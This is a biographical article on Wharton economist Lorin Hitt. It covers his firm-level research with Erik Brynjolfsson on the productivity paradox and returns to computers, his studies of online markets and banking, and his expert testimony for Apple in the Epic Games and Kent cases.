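# Lorin Hitt's career in the economics of information technology

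## How did Lorin Hitt come to study the economics of computers?

Lorin M. Hitt is the Zhang Jindong Professor of Operations, Information and Decisions at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He studies what information technology (IT), meaning computers, software, networks and the staff who build and run them, is worth to the firms that pay for it. He became known in the 1990s for his work with Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measuring what computers added to the output of several hundred large American firms. He still lists IT and productivity as his central subject on his Wharton faculty page, *Lorin M. Hitt*.

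Hitt came to the economics of computers from engineering. He put himself through Brown University by writing computer test code and software, according to a profile in Wharton Magazine. He earned two degrees in electrical engineering there, a bachelor's (ScB) magna cum laude in 1988 and a master's (ScM) in 1989; the dates are from Almanac's *Lorin Hitt*, a University of Pennsylvania notice of his appointment to a chair in 2008. He worked briefly as an engineer, then spent three years as a strategy consultant at Oliver, Wyman & Co., where he did computer-based data analysis for the financial services industry. He grew tired of the near-constant travel and left for a doctorate at MIT's Sloan School of Management. He must have started on the subject soon after arriving, since his first paper with Brynjolfsson is dated March 1993.

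### The productivity paradox

Productivity is the ratio of what a firm or country produces to what it uses to produce it. In the United States, output per hour of work grew 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Computers spread through American offices during the slowdown. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, estimated that the country's computing power had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. Heavy spending on computers did not show up in the productivity figures, a puzzle that became known as the productivity paradox.

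In 1987 Stephen Roach, chief economist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, published a study that drew attention to weak productivity growth despite heavy investment in information technology (IT). He set out the figures in *Technology and the Services Sector*, a chapter that draws on his work for the bank. Service industries owned 84 percent of the country's IT in 1985. IT's share of their capital stock rose from 6.4 percent in 1970 to 15.5 percent in 1985. For banks, the share rose from an average of 3.9 percent in the 1970s to 26.3 percent in 1985. Yet national productivity growth failed to pick up in the 1980s, and the weakness was increasingly in services, since manufacturing was recovering. Roach defined IT broadly to include telephone equipment, instruments and photocopiers. The communications industry held about 45 percent of the services total, largely because of the telephone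 network, so his totals are only a loose guide to computers. He also thought better uses of the technology could still bring a return.

In the same year the economist Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, gave the puzzle its best-known wording in a book review for The New York Times. He wrote that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the surrounding passage, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Solow remarked that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan, during the supposed technological revolution.

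Roach later made the same charge about office work. By his figures, output per production worker grew 16.9 percent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell 6.6 percent. Brynjolfsson objected that counting office staff can be misleading. If scheduling software lets a firm replace two truck drivers with one clerk, the firm becomes more productive but has more office workers for the same output.

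Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four, and he leaned towards mismeasurement. Statisticians count output poorly when computers improve quality, variety or convenience. A clothing maker that offers more colors and sizes gives customers something they value, but each shirt costs more to make, so measured productivity falls. Cash machines can lower a bank's measured productivity if they lead customers to write fewer checks. Skeptics replied that service had got worse by many measures, and they doubted the value of variety such as six dozen brands of breakfast cereal.

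The other hopeful explanation was delay, since people need time to learn a new technology and firms need time to rearrange work around it. Brynjolfsson cited the economic historian Paul David on the electrification of factories, where the large gains took twenty years to arrive. Those gains came when firms put up new buildings and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work, which the shafts and rods of steam power had not allowed.

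A gloomier possibility was that gains only shift between firms. A company that learns of a change in demand before its rivals may profit entirely at their expense, so its computers are profitable for the company but add nothing to national output. Brynjolfsson called this redistribution. He used "mismanagement" to describe waste by managers who could not measure the returns on IT and so might buy it when they should not, build inefficient systems, or lose the savings to organizational slack.

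National statistics could not settle the matter, and Brynjolfsson used rough arithmetic to explain why. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10 percent of a year's gross national product. At a return of 20 percent, it would raise national output by about 2 percent. But the country had taken some 30 years to build up that stock, so the gain would add about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Any return between minus 20 and plus 40 percent would have changed annual growth by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Oil shocks and other influences on the economy would hide an effect that small.

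### From national totals to single firms

Hitt was "somewhat skeptical" of the case against computers, as Wharton Magazine put it, and began looking for evidence in the early 1990s. With data on several hundred firms, a researcher can compare heavy and light users of computers in the same year and industry, which is impossible with national totals.

The rival explanations also predict different results for firms. If IT were mostly waste, heavy users should produce no more than light users with the same staff and other equipment. If IT only moved customers from one firm to another, heavy users should look productive. In *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1993) added that a better product can raise its maker's sales even when official price indexes miss the improvement and the industry as a whole seems not to grow. A positive result for single firms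 would therefore count against the waste explanation, but it could not establish on its own that the whole economy had gained.

Computers' effect on output was hard to measure with older data. In most older data sets, computers made up only about 1 percent of firms' expenses, so random disturbances easily hid their effect. G. W. Loveman had concluded in 1988 that IT added nothing to output, but he had data on just 60 business units of 20 firms. The margin of error on his implied return exceeded 300 percentage points in either direction, so his results were consistent with computers being either useless or very lucrative.

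Brynjolfsson and Hitt found a larger source in an annual survey by International Data Group (IDG), a technology publisher and research company. Since 1987 IDG had asked the managers of computer departments at large firms about their machines and budgets. The survey identified each firm, which let them match the answers to published accounts. This gave them 1,121 observations on 367 firms, each covering one firm in one year between 1987 and 1991. Together, the firms produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991.

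To analyze the data they used a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs. A bakery's production function would tell its owner how many loaves to expect from a given number of bakers, ovens and sacks of flour. Brynjolfsson and Hitt chose a standard form, the Cobb-Douglas function, with four inputs:

Q = A × Cᵃ × Kᵇ × Sᶜ × Lᵈ

Q is output, C is computer capital, K is all other capital, S is spending on computer staff, and L is other labor and expenses. A is a constant that can differ by year and industry. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a regression can estimate the exponents.

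Each exponent is an output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. Suppose a firm has $1 billion of output a year, $10 million of computers and an output elasticity of 0.005 for computers. If it spends $100,000 on 1 percent more computers, its output rises by 0.005 percent, or $50,000 a year. Each extra dollar of computers brings in 50 cents a year, a gross return of 50 percent before depreciation. A small elasticity can therefore mean a large return, because firms own few computers relative to their output.

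An elasticity of this kind is an average, and firms differ widely in what they get from similar equipment. Hitt explains this with complements, two investments that are each worth more when the other is also made. He illustrated the idea to Wharton Magazine with a case that researchers at MIT had studied. A consumer products company spent millions on computerized manufacturing equipment for a weak plant. The equipment let small teams switch quickly between products, but productivity fell because the workers set it to reproduce their old methods. Managers then replaced individual piece rates with pay for team output, trained the workers in problem solving and let them set more of their own schedules. In time the plant became one of the company's most productive. The new work rules would presumably have achieved less with the old production line.

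The plant's training program is also an example of intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. The company pays for training once and benefits for years, as it does with a machine. Accountants, however, usually book spending on training and software as a cost of the current year. Brynjolfsson noted in his 1993 review that when such spending keeps rising, each new round of costs hides the benefits of earlier rounds, making computers look less productive than they are. Hitt advised managers to treat a major reorganization as a long-term investment in a new asset. In *Beyond computation*, an essay from Hitt's years as an assistant professor, he and Brynjolfsson likewise wrote that organizational "investments" have a large influence on the value of IT.

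### The doctoral thesis

Hitt received his doctorate in management from MIT Sloan in 1996, with a concentration in information technology and economics. Brynjolfsson supervised his thesis, *Economic analysis of information technology and organization* (1996). Brynjolfsson was also a recent Sloan graduate, and Thomas W. Malone had supervised his thesis, *Information technology and the re-organization of work* (1991). Both titles connect technology with how firms organize themselves, as do Hitt's papers from these years.

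Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed their 1993 study with two working papers in 1994, *Computers and economic growth* and *Information technology as a factor of production*. Hitt was also first author of a conference paper, *The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994), which separated three questions that researchers had been treating as one: whether computers raise productivity, whether they raise profits, and whether they benefit consumers.

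Computers can raise productivity and benefit consumers without raising profits. Suppose every trucking company can buy the same route-planning software. Each then delivers more with fewer trucks, but competition forces them all to cut prices, and the savings go to their customers. A company keeps extra profit only if something stops rivals from copying it or new firms from entering the market. Hitt and Brynjolfsson tested for all three effects in the same set of 367 firms, so that differences in data could not explain differences in the results. To estimate the benefit to consumers, they used the steep fall in the price of computing. The amounts buyers purchased as the price fell showed how much they would have been willing to pay, and the gap between that and the actual price was their gain. The paper reported higher productivity and large benefits to consumers, but no measurable improvement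 in business performance.

The paper that most clearly reflects the organizational side of the thesis title is *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries* (1999), which Hitt wrote alone. A doctoral dissertation fellowship from MIT's Industrial Performance Center helped pay for the work, though he finished the paper at Wharton, which he had joined in 1996. He asked whether IT changes what firms do for themselves. He measured vertical integration, the extent to which a firm makes its own supplies instead of buying them, and diversification, the spread of a firm across different lines of business.

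A firm has internal coordination costs, such as managing its own departments, and external ones, such as finding suppliers, writing contracts and guarding against being exploited by them. Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin had argued in 1987 that IT makes coordination cheaper and so favors buying from outside. Hitt had no direct measure of coordination costs, so he worked out how a fall in each kind would change a firm's structure.

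| Effect of IT on coordination costs | Vertical integration | Diversification |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers external costs only | Falls | No change |
| Lowers internal costs only, or lowers them more | Rises | Rises |
| Lowers both, external costs more | Falls | Rises |
| No effect | No change | No change |

He then examined 549 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Firms that used more IT were substantially less integrated and slightly more diversified, as expected if IT lowers both internal and external costs but lowers external costs more. The diversification result distinguishes this explanation from the simpler one that IT lowers only external costs, but the evidence for it was weak.

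Cause could also run the other way, since a firm that decides for unrelated reasons to buy its parts from outside will need more IT to deal with its suppliers. Hitt treated IT and firm structure as complements, estimated the two directions separately, and found signs of both. He got similar results when he compared each firm with itself over time to remove the influence of fixed traits, such as an unusually skilled workforce. He did not claim to have ruled out every other explanation.

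## What did Hitt and Erik Brynjolfsson find about computers and productivity?

Hitt and Brynjolfsson found that computers substantially raised the output of the large American firms that bought them, but saw no sign of unusually high profits. The gains were larger over several years than over one, and larger in firms that also changed how they worked. These findings come from four studies published between 1996 and 2003.

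### The return on a dollar of computers

*Paradox Lost?* (1996), the first of these studies, completed work that Brynjolfsson and Hitt had begun in 1993. Using data on 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991, they reported that computer capital earned a gross return averaging 81 percent a year. They concluded that the productivity paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among the firms in their sample.

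They used the same production function as in 1993, with computer capital as a separate input. In logarithms it reads:

log Q = log A + a log C + b log K + c log S + d log L

Multiplying the output elasticity of computers (a) by the ratio of output to computer capital (Q/C) gives the dollars of extra output per dollar of computer capital.

As an illustration, take a firm with output of $1,000 million a year, computer capital of $20 million and an elasticity of 0.016:

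0.016 × 1,000 / 20 = $0.80

Suppose each extra dollar of computer capital adds 80 cents to a firm's yearly output. This is a gross return because it leaves out the cost of owning the computers, which lose value quickly as better and cheaper ones come out. In their 2000 essay *Beyond computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt put the yearly cost of a dollar of computers at about 42 cents, which covers the loss of value and the return that investors require. That would leave 38 cents, but the firm may also have paid for software, training and reorganization not counted as computer capital, and those costs could use up the rest.

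Other researchers got similar results. Estimates by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, by Lichtenberg, and by Dewan and Min generally exceeded 60 cents of output per dollar of computers. Most estimates for computer staff exceeded $1 of output per dollar of pay, and some were as high as $6.

### Higher productivity without higher profit

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) developed their 1994 conference paper into *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus*, which kept the earlier paper's separate tests of productivity, profit and the benefit to consumers. Using data on 370 large firms from 1988 to 1992, they tested whether the heaviest users of computers were also the most profitable by comparing IT spending with measures of profitability.

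They again found higher productivity and large benefits to consumers, but no evidence of "supranormal" profits, those above what investors need to keep their money in a business. They became more careful about this result as they revised the paper. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists a 1995 version called *Creating Value and Destroying Profits?*. In the next version, *Productivity without Profit?* (1996), Hitt and Brynjolfsson wrote that the benefits "have not resulted in" supranormal profits. In the published abstract, they wrote only that they did not find evidence of such profits. The change matters because profits vary for many reasons, so a modest effect of computers could easily go unnoticed.

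The three results are compatible because competition can make firms pass the gains on to customers, as with the trucking companies' route-planning software. Computers can still be worth buying for a firm whose profits stay the same, because without them it might have lost customers to its rivals.

Brynjolfsson (1996), in *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, also used the demand for IT to estimate buyers' gain, and put computers' contribution at about 0.3 percent a year. That is close to other economists' estimate, based on data from the 1970s and 1980s, that computers were adding 0.3 percentage points a year to national output growth.

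Hitt told Wharton Magazine in 2000 that spending more on technology and cutting more staff gave a firm little advantage, because competitors could easily do the same. He thought firms had a better chance of keeping more of the gain from technology if they redesigned their organizations and used it to offer customers something new.

### Why computers paid more in some firms

In *Beyond computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical products company they call MacroMed. It is probably the company whose workers set flexible new machines to reproduce their old methods. One worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That made sense with the old equipment, but with the new machines it left piles of half-finished goods. Management eventually put the machines in a new plant with handpicked young employees who did not have the old habits.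 Productivity improved so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Rivals could buy similar machines but would still have had to work out how to use them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998), in *Beyond the productivity paradox*, warned that firms can end up worse off if they buy computers without adopting new ways of working.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson worked with Timothy Bresnahan, an economist at Stanford, to test whether computers and new work practices are complements. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (1999) combined a mid-1990s survey of about 400 large firms with data on the same firms' computers, staff and output from 1987 to 1994. The survey asked who made decisions, how educated the workers were and how the firm chose new staff. The main estimates use 250 firms, according to a later study,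 *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version of the 1999 paper in 2002.

They first looked at whether the practices occur together. Firms with more IT gave more authority to individuals and teams, employed more skilled and educated workers, and paid more attention to education when hiring. This alone does not show that the practices are complements, since some managers may adopt them all just because they like new ideas.

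A second test therefore measured whether firms that combined IT with decentralized work produced more, which they should not if managers were only following fashion. IT elasticity was about 13 percent higher in more decentralized firms, which would raise the return in the illustrative firm above from 80 cents to about 90 cents. Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralization were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

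That difference is useful, but small compared with the gap between an 80-cent return and a 42-cent cost. The survey also recorded work practices only once, near the end of the period, so it could not show whether firms reorganized before or after they bought computers. The output test makes the fashion explanation less likely, but it does not rule out the possibility that unusually good managers both delegate more and choose better computer systems.

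The study also bears on wages. Economists use the term "skill-biased technical change" for technology that raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Bresnahan and colleagues found that much of this effect came through reorganization. Computers made it worthwhile to give line workers broader jobs and let teams manage themselves, and firms that did so needed more skilled people. Managers in the survey also believed that IT had increased the skill their jobs required and the autonomy of their workers.

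### Larger returns over several years

If reorganization takes years, comparing one year with the next should miss much of the benefit of computers. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) measured growth at 527 large firms over intervals of different lengths between 1987 and 1994. Computers brought in about as much as they cost over one year, but their contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years.

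The data on the firms' computers came from Computer Intelligence Infocorp, which surveyed about 25,000 sites belonging to the 1,000 largest American firms. Its interviewers recorded individual pieces of equipment, and the company estimated their market value. The figures covered hardware only and excluded software, computer staff and telecommunications equipment.

An earlier draft explains the method in detail. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, had 599 firms at that stage, the number that Wharton Magazine reported. They began with each firm's output growth and subtracted the part they could attribute to ordinary capital and labor. The remainder is growth in multifactor productivity, the output that a firm gets from a given set of inputs. They then compared it with the growth of the firm's computer capital:

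growth in Q − (s × growth in K) − (w × growth in L) = constant + a × growth in C + error

Here s and w are the costs of capital and labor as shares of output, and L is all labor. Computer costs were about 1 percent of output. An elasticity of about 0.01 would therefore mean computers earned only a normal return, and a higher one would mean they raised productivity. The draft's simplest estimates, without adjustments for year or industry, were as follows.

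| Interval | Elasticity of computers | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.004 | 3,936 |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.005 | 3,364 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | 0.007 | 2,775 |
| 4 years | 0.023 | 0.007 | 2,190 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.008 | 1,606 |
| 6 years | 0.024 | 0.010 | 1,020 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.015 | 488 |

The increase is uneven, since the three-year estimate is close to zero. The seven-year estimate is the highest but also the least certain, because eight years of data allow few seven-year comparisons. The four- and five-year estimates are stronger evidence that the effect grows with time.

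Errors in the computer data could explain part of this pattern. A mistake in counting machines can exceed the real change over one year but matters less over seven, when the real change is larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledged this, but pointed out that such errors would make the short-term estimates too low, so the higher long-term figures would be more accurate.

### Did successful firms simply buy more computers?

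A firm that has a good year may spend some of its earnings on computers, so high output and new computers would appear together in the data even if the computers did not raise output. Doms, Dunne and Troske had found in 1997 that factories with advanced equipment were often already more productive than others before they installed it.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson's simplest reply was to compare each firm with its own past. In *Information Technology as a Factor of Production*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1994) found that lasting differences between firms might account for as much as half of the measured benefit of IT. They also found that the return on IT was at least as high in firms that had not grown during the period as in firms that had, which is hard to explain if IT spending merely follows success.

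They also used instrumental variables to isolate the part of computer spending that a firm's success did not cause. These are factors that affect how many computers a firm buys but are otherwise unconnected with its output. One instrument in the draft of *Computing Productivity* was the share of a firm's personal computers already on a network, since a firm with a network can add machines more cheaply than one that relies on a mainframe. With these instruments, the one-year elasticity rose from 0.010 to 0.020. Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred that firms with unexpectedly good sales increase other spending, such as labor, before they buy computers.

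Hitt and Brynjolfsson admitted that their instruments were "clearly less than ideal". A firm may have built its network early because it was well run, in which case the network is connected with output after all. The instruments also make the finding about time less clear, because the elasticity was 0.034 over three years, 0.019 over five and 0.036 over seven, with wide margins of error.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson also used research and development as a check. Successful firms might be expected to spend their extra money on research as well as computers, so if success were driving the results, the measured effect of research should also grow over longer intervals. They found no such trend.

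These replies make it unlikely that windfalls explain the whole result. They are less effective against the possibility that a firm improves over several years for some other reason and buys computers along the way, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt conceded was very hard to examine. In *Beyond computation* they wrote that there was "a fair amount of causality in both directions", so the 81 percent is better read as a measure of how closely computers and output are associated than as what a typical firm would gain by buying more computers.

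### Hidden investments

Computers will also look too profitable if the calculation leaves out some of what firms spent to make them useful. Brynjolfsson and Hitt largely agreed with this objection and included it in their explanation. In the draft, they described a "missing mass" of inputs that firms acquire along with computers, and tried to work out how large it would have to be.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson first corrected for computers and computer staff that the data had counted as ordinary capital and labor. After this correction, each dollar spent on the use of computers produced about $1.20 of output in the short run and $1.80 in the long run, compared with a normal return of $1.00. Uncounted technical spending, such as software, could explain the remaining gap only if firms had spent about $6.50 on it for each dollar of measured computer input, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought implausibly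 large. Such spending also would not explain why the return increased with time, so they attributed much of the gap to training and reorganization.

Large hidden costs are plausible given what companies spend on individual projects. *Beyond computation* cites a survey of companies that installed enterprise resource planning systems, software that runs a firm's accounts, orders and inventory together. The average start-up cost was $20.5 million. Hardware accounted for less than 4 percent and software for 16 percent, while most of the rest went to consultants and training. The total did not include the time of the companies' own managers and staff.

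The explanation fits the evidence, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt only calculated how much hidden investment would make the return normal. They did not add up what the firms had actually spent, so the net return on a computer project, with all its costs included, remained unknown. Hitt later used stock-market values to estimate the hidden assets.

### Robert Gordon and the wider economy

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted that computers had done much for the productivity of the industries that used them, though he accepted that productivity had risen enormously in the industry that made them. When computers become cheaper and a firm buys more of them, its output may grow simply because it uses more equipment. Gordon saw little evidence of any further gain. He estimated that computers added about one percentage point a year to national output growth in the late 1990s.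 Other economists' estimates were similar, so he disagreed with them mainly about productivity in the industries that used computers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt replied that official statistics can hide what users gain from computers. Suppose an insurance company keeps its IT budget the same for two years while the price of computing halves. National accounts then record it as using twice as much IT, so it must produce more to keep its measured productivity from falling. Output is also hard to measure in services. By the official figures, a bank around 2000 was only about 80 percent as productive as a bank in 1977, although its customers could by then use 139,000 cash machines at any hour. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought these figures did not reflect reality.

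The firm data are more direct evidence against Gordon, since all the industries in the sample used computers and the longer comparisons showed gains beyond a normal return. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that computers added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to the firms' output and productivity growth. But the firms produced only about 15 percent of national output, and the sample largely left out banks and insurers. Some of the firms' gains may have come at the expense of competitors, and other benefits may have gone to customers and firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and Hitt wrote that they could not tell whether the effect on the whole economy was larger or smaller than the firms' own returns.

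Their explanation of the high returns also weakens their case against Gordon. If the extra output only repays hidden spending on training and reorganization, computer users were getting an ordinary return on a larger investment than the data showed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt answered that national accounts should count the hidden spending as investment, which would raise measured output while firms were making those investments. The government had already begun counting software as investment, which added 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points to measured average annual growth in the 1990s.

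## What has Hitt done at Wharton and in his profession?

Hitt has worked at Wharton since 1996 and now holds his third named professorship there. Besides his research on productivity, he has studied how firms compete online, won many teaching prizes and testified for companies in lawsuits. His best-known testimony was for Apple. A California judge used much of his data but rejected the market definition behind his main conclusion, and a London tribunal later criticized him sharply.

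### Appointments and teaching

Hitt was an assistant professor when Wharton Magazine profiled him in 2000. He later became Alberto Vitale Term Associate Professor and then a full professor. On July 1, 2008, he took up the Class of 1942 Term Professorship, according to Almanac. The University of Pennsylvania awards that chair for contributions to scholarship and undergraduate teaching, and rotates it among its four undergraduate schools every five years. On that schedule, his term would have ended in 2013. He has since become the Zhang Jindong Professor, though his Wharton School page gives no date for the appointment.

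His department, formerly called Operations and Information Management, is now Operations, Information and Decisions. He teaches its database course, where students with little or no background learn mostly by writing code in SQL, a language for retrieving and analyzing stored data. His past courses, according to the Wharton School, include one on building analysis tools in Excel, doctoral seminars on information systems, and Online Business Models, which applies the economics of information to digital media, social networks, financial services and online retail.

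Hitt won the university's Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching in 1998, two years after he arrived, and Wharton's David Hauck Award in 1999. By 2008 he had also won the teaching award of Wharton's undergraduate division eight times. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that promotes his work as an expert witness, now says he has won it more than ten times.

Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists three of his doctoral students: Eli Snir (2000), Guodong Gao (2005) and Fangyun Tan (2012). The list may well be incomplete. Gao later wrote with Hitt about online reviews of craft beer and about IT and trademarks. By December 2015 Gao was an associate editor for information systems at Management Science, a leading journal in the field, according to its masthead, *Editorial Board* (2015). Hitt was not on the board then.

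### Prices and customers online

Around 2000, many people expected the internet to push prices down to a single low level, since customers could compare sellers with almost no effort. Hitt, Eric Clemons of Wharton and Il-Horn Hann of Carnegie Mellon University tested this prediction on online travel agents. Airline tickets suit the test because a seat on a given flight is much the same whoever sells it, so an agent that charges more than its rivals should lose customers.

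The three found that prices for the same ticket differed by as much as 25 percent, or $100 on a $400 ticket, and they saw no evidence that prices had converged. Typical differences were presumably smaller.

Hitt's explanation was that the internet had replaced old search costs with new ones. A customer still had to sign up with each agent, learn its website and enter the same travel plans again. People had also become less patient. Hitt told Wharton Magazine that someone who would drive half an hour to check a price at another store would not wait half an hour at a computer.

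Some agents seemed to use this impatience to sort their customers. They combined low prices with a complicated website, assuming that skilled computer users would work harder for a bargain. Others charged more and made their sites easy to use. Agents also targeted different kinds of travelers, so they competed less directly. The study qualifies Hitt's earlier finding that competition passes much of the benefit of IT on to customers, because competition on the early web was weaker than it looked.

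In his research on online banking, Hitt returned to the industry he had served as a consultant. IDEAS/RePEc's *Lorin Moultrie Hitt* lists a 1998 working paper he wrote with Frances Frei and Patrick Harker on how financial firms decide on technology. Hitt and Frei, who was at Harvard by the time of the magazine profile, also studied PC banking at seven banks with assets of $30 billion to $200 billion. They examined what the banks had spent, their reasons and the results, and compared the records of customers who banked by computer with those of customers who did not.

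The banks hoped to save money. The consulting firm Booz-Allen & Hamilton had estimated that an extra transaction cost 4 cents online and $1.44 with a teller. But only about 3 percent of customers used PC banking, or 30,000 at a bank with a million customers. If each of those 30,000 made 20 fewer teller visits a year, saving $1.40 each time, the bank would save $840,000 a year before paying to build and support the system. Hitt and Frei found that such savings were very hard to achieve. The banks' online services were also too alike for any of them to stand out.

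They did find that PC banking attracted profitable customers. Its users were wealthier, two to six years younger, and more likely to be married and to own a home. They had larger balances and bought more of the bank's products. Since PC banking could not have changed their age or marital status, it is more likely that profitable customers chose the service than that the service made them profitable. Its main value to a bank was then in keeping these customers, and Hitt suggested designing products for them. He expected the advantage to fade as the rest of the population came online.

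Hitt continued to study online markets, including how the cost of changing brokers affects pricing at online discount brokerages and how automatic recommendations influence what people buy. The Journal of Management Information Systems published his 2004 paper with Clemons on the risk that a company will misuse information its business partners share with it. In 2011 it published his paper with Xinxin Li and Z. John Zhang on product reviews.

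In an unfinished paper, Hitt, Ruben Lobel and Ozge Yapar examine why the carmaker Tesla let its competitors use its patents for free. They treat electric cars as a two-sided market, in which two groups, here drivers and the owners of charging stations, each benefit from the other's presence. If rivals use Tesla's technology to sell more electric cars, more charging stations may open, which makes a Tesla more attractive to buy. Under some conditions, helping a competitor can therefore raise Tesla's profit. Hitt's most prominent work in court concerned another two-sided market, Apple's App Store, which connects people who use apps with the developers who write them.

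### Epic Games v. Apple

Hitt describes himself as an occasional expert witness in cases about IT and consumer products. Cornerstone Research lists his testimony in cases involving Volkswagen, Boeing and Southwest Airlines, Intel and the makers of flat-panel displays. Much of this work involves testing statistical methods the other side proposes, such as those for measuring damages. The firm, which has an interest in presenting him well, credits him with finding the flaws that led a judge to reject the plaintiffs' analyses and dismiss one of the Volkswagen diesel cases.

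Apple retained Hitt as an expert witness in the lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, brought against it in 2020 over the App Store. Apple allowed iPhone and iPad owners to get apps only through its own store, and it generally took 30 percent of what they paid for apps and for digital goods inside them. Epic broke its contract by adding its own payment system to Fortnite, and Apple removed the game. Apple filed Hitt's written testimony in April 2021, days before the trial, as MacRumors' *Apple Files Expert Witness Testimony Ahead of Upcoming Trial With Epic* (2021) reported.

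Much of the case depended on which rivals to count. Epic treated the distribution of apps on Apple's devices as a separate market in which Apple had no competitors. Apple defined the market as all digital video games, including those on consoles and personal computers. Using Apple's definition, Hitt calculated that the App Store received 37.5 percent of American spending on digital games. He argued that a share that size was inconsistent with market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level.

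Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted neither side's market. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), she settled on games for mobile devices, and on a worldwide market where Hitt had counted only the United States. She wrote that his analysis helped the court but was "overbroad" for this market. She then made her own estimate for 2017 from Apple's internal records, which put Apple's share of all video gaming at 24 percent and mobile games' share at 42 percent:

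24 / 42 = 57.1 percent

Whether to include consoles and computers depended on whether players would switch to them if Apple raised its prices. Hitt studied this using three natural experiments, which are events outside a researcher's control that change conditions for some people but not others.

One study used companion apps for consoles and computer games. Hitt assumed that people who had downloaded such an app were likely to own another gaming device. Their spending on iPhone and iPad games grew 19 percent, compared with 24 percent for a control group, which suggests that they spent some of their money elsewhere. But they also spent more on Apple's devices than the control group did, so they may have been keener players.

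Another was the arrival of Fortnite on the Nintendo Switch, a portable console. Spending on the game through Apple devices fell afterwards, but spending across all platforms also fell, by 33 percent, in the same period. Hitt therefore compared Apple players who started playing on the Switch with those who did not, and found that the Switch players spent relatively less through Apple devices. Epic's expert Michael Cragg pointed out that people who used both devices increased their total spending and playing time. The Switch may have made them more interested in the game without replacing their Apple device.

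The removal of Fortnite from the App Store was the most direct test, because players could no longer get the game there. Hitt found that 22 to 38 percent of those who had played only on Apple devices moved to another platform, and that Epic kept 81 to 88 percent of its revenue from everyone who had played on an Apple device. David Evans, another expert for Epic, objected that much of this money came from people who had already been spending on other platforms and continued to do so.

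Gonzalez Rogers agreed with Hitt that Evans had probably underestimated switching by concentrating on players who used mainly or only Apple devices. The players this left out, who also used other devices, accounted for 85 percent of Fortnite's Apple revenue in the first half of 2020. But she found Hitt's three experiments equally consistent with people adding a device and with people replacing one, and left the question open.

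The judge gave less weight to his evidence on prices. Hitt had averaged Apple's commission across apps, including free ones on which Apple collects nothing, and got 8.1 percent for games and 4.7 percent for all apps in the 2019 financial year. He argued that the average had fallen over time and that this, too, was inconsistent with market power. She answered that free apps help Apple sell phones, so Apple benefits from them without a commission. Developers who sold goods inside their apps generally still paid 30 percent. She found Hitt's average unhelpful, and also the calculations of Epic's experts, who left out free apps.

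GamesIndustry.biz's *Epic grills Apple expert on "frictionless" outside-app spending* also describes a difficult cross-examination of Hitt. He had reported that players of eight of the App Store's 25 highest-earning games could avoid Apple's commission by buying content through a web browser. This mattered because a higher commission would be hard to sustain if customers could easily pay elsewhere. In court, Epic's lawyer tried to buy content this way for two of the eight games, Candy Crush Saga and Clash Royale, and failed. Hitt replied that his research team had found the links and that he would have to check them. Gonzalez Rogers asked whether he had tried any game besides Fortnite, since the process "looked pretty difficult". He stood by his team's findings but could not show how the purchases worked.

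The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Apple on every count except one. It found that Apple had broken a California law on unfair competition by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Epic had failed to prove an illegal monopoly, but that she did not consider one impossible. Apple therefore won more because of gaps in Epic's evidence than because of Hitt's figure of 37.5 percent.

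### The London case

Hitt testified for Apple again in early 2025, in a case that Rachael Kent brought on behalf of about 36 million British users of Apple devices. She argued that Apple's commission was unlawfully high and that developers had passed part of it on to their customers. Hitt wrote four expert reports and gave evidence on five days of the trial.

In *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), a three-member panel of the Competition Appeal Tribunal wrote that Hitt "seemed not fully to understand his duties to the Tribunal as an expert". It found that he often acted as an advocate for Apple and ignored inconvenient evidence, including different positions he had taken in other lawsuits. It also found that he used some evidence selectively and was willing to maintain arguments that were obviously incorrect.

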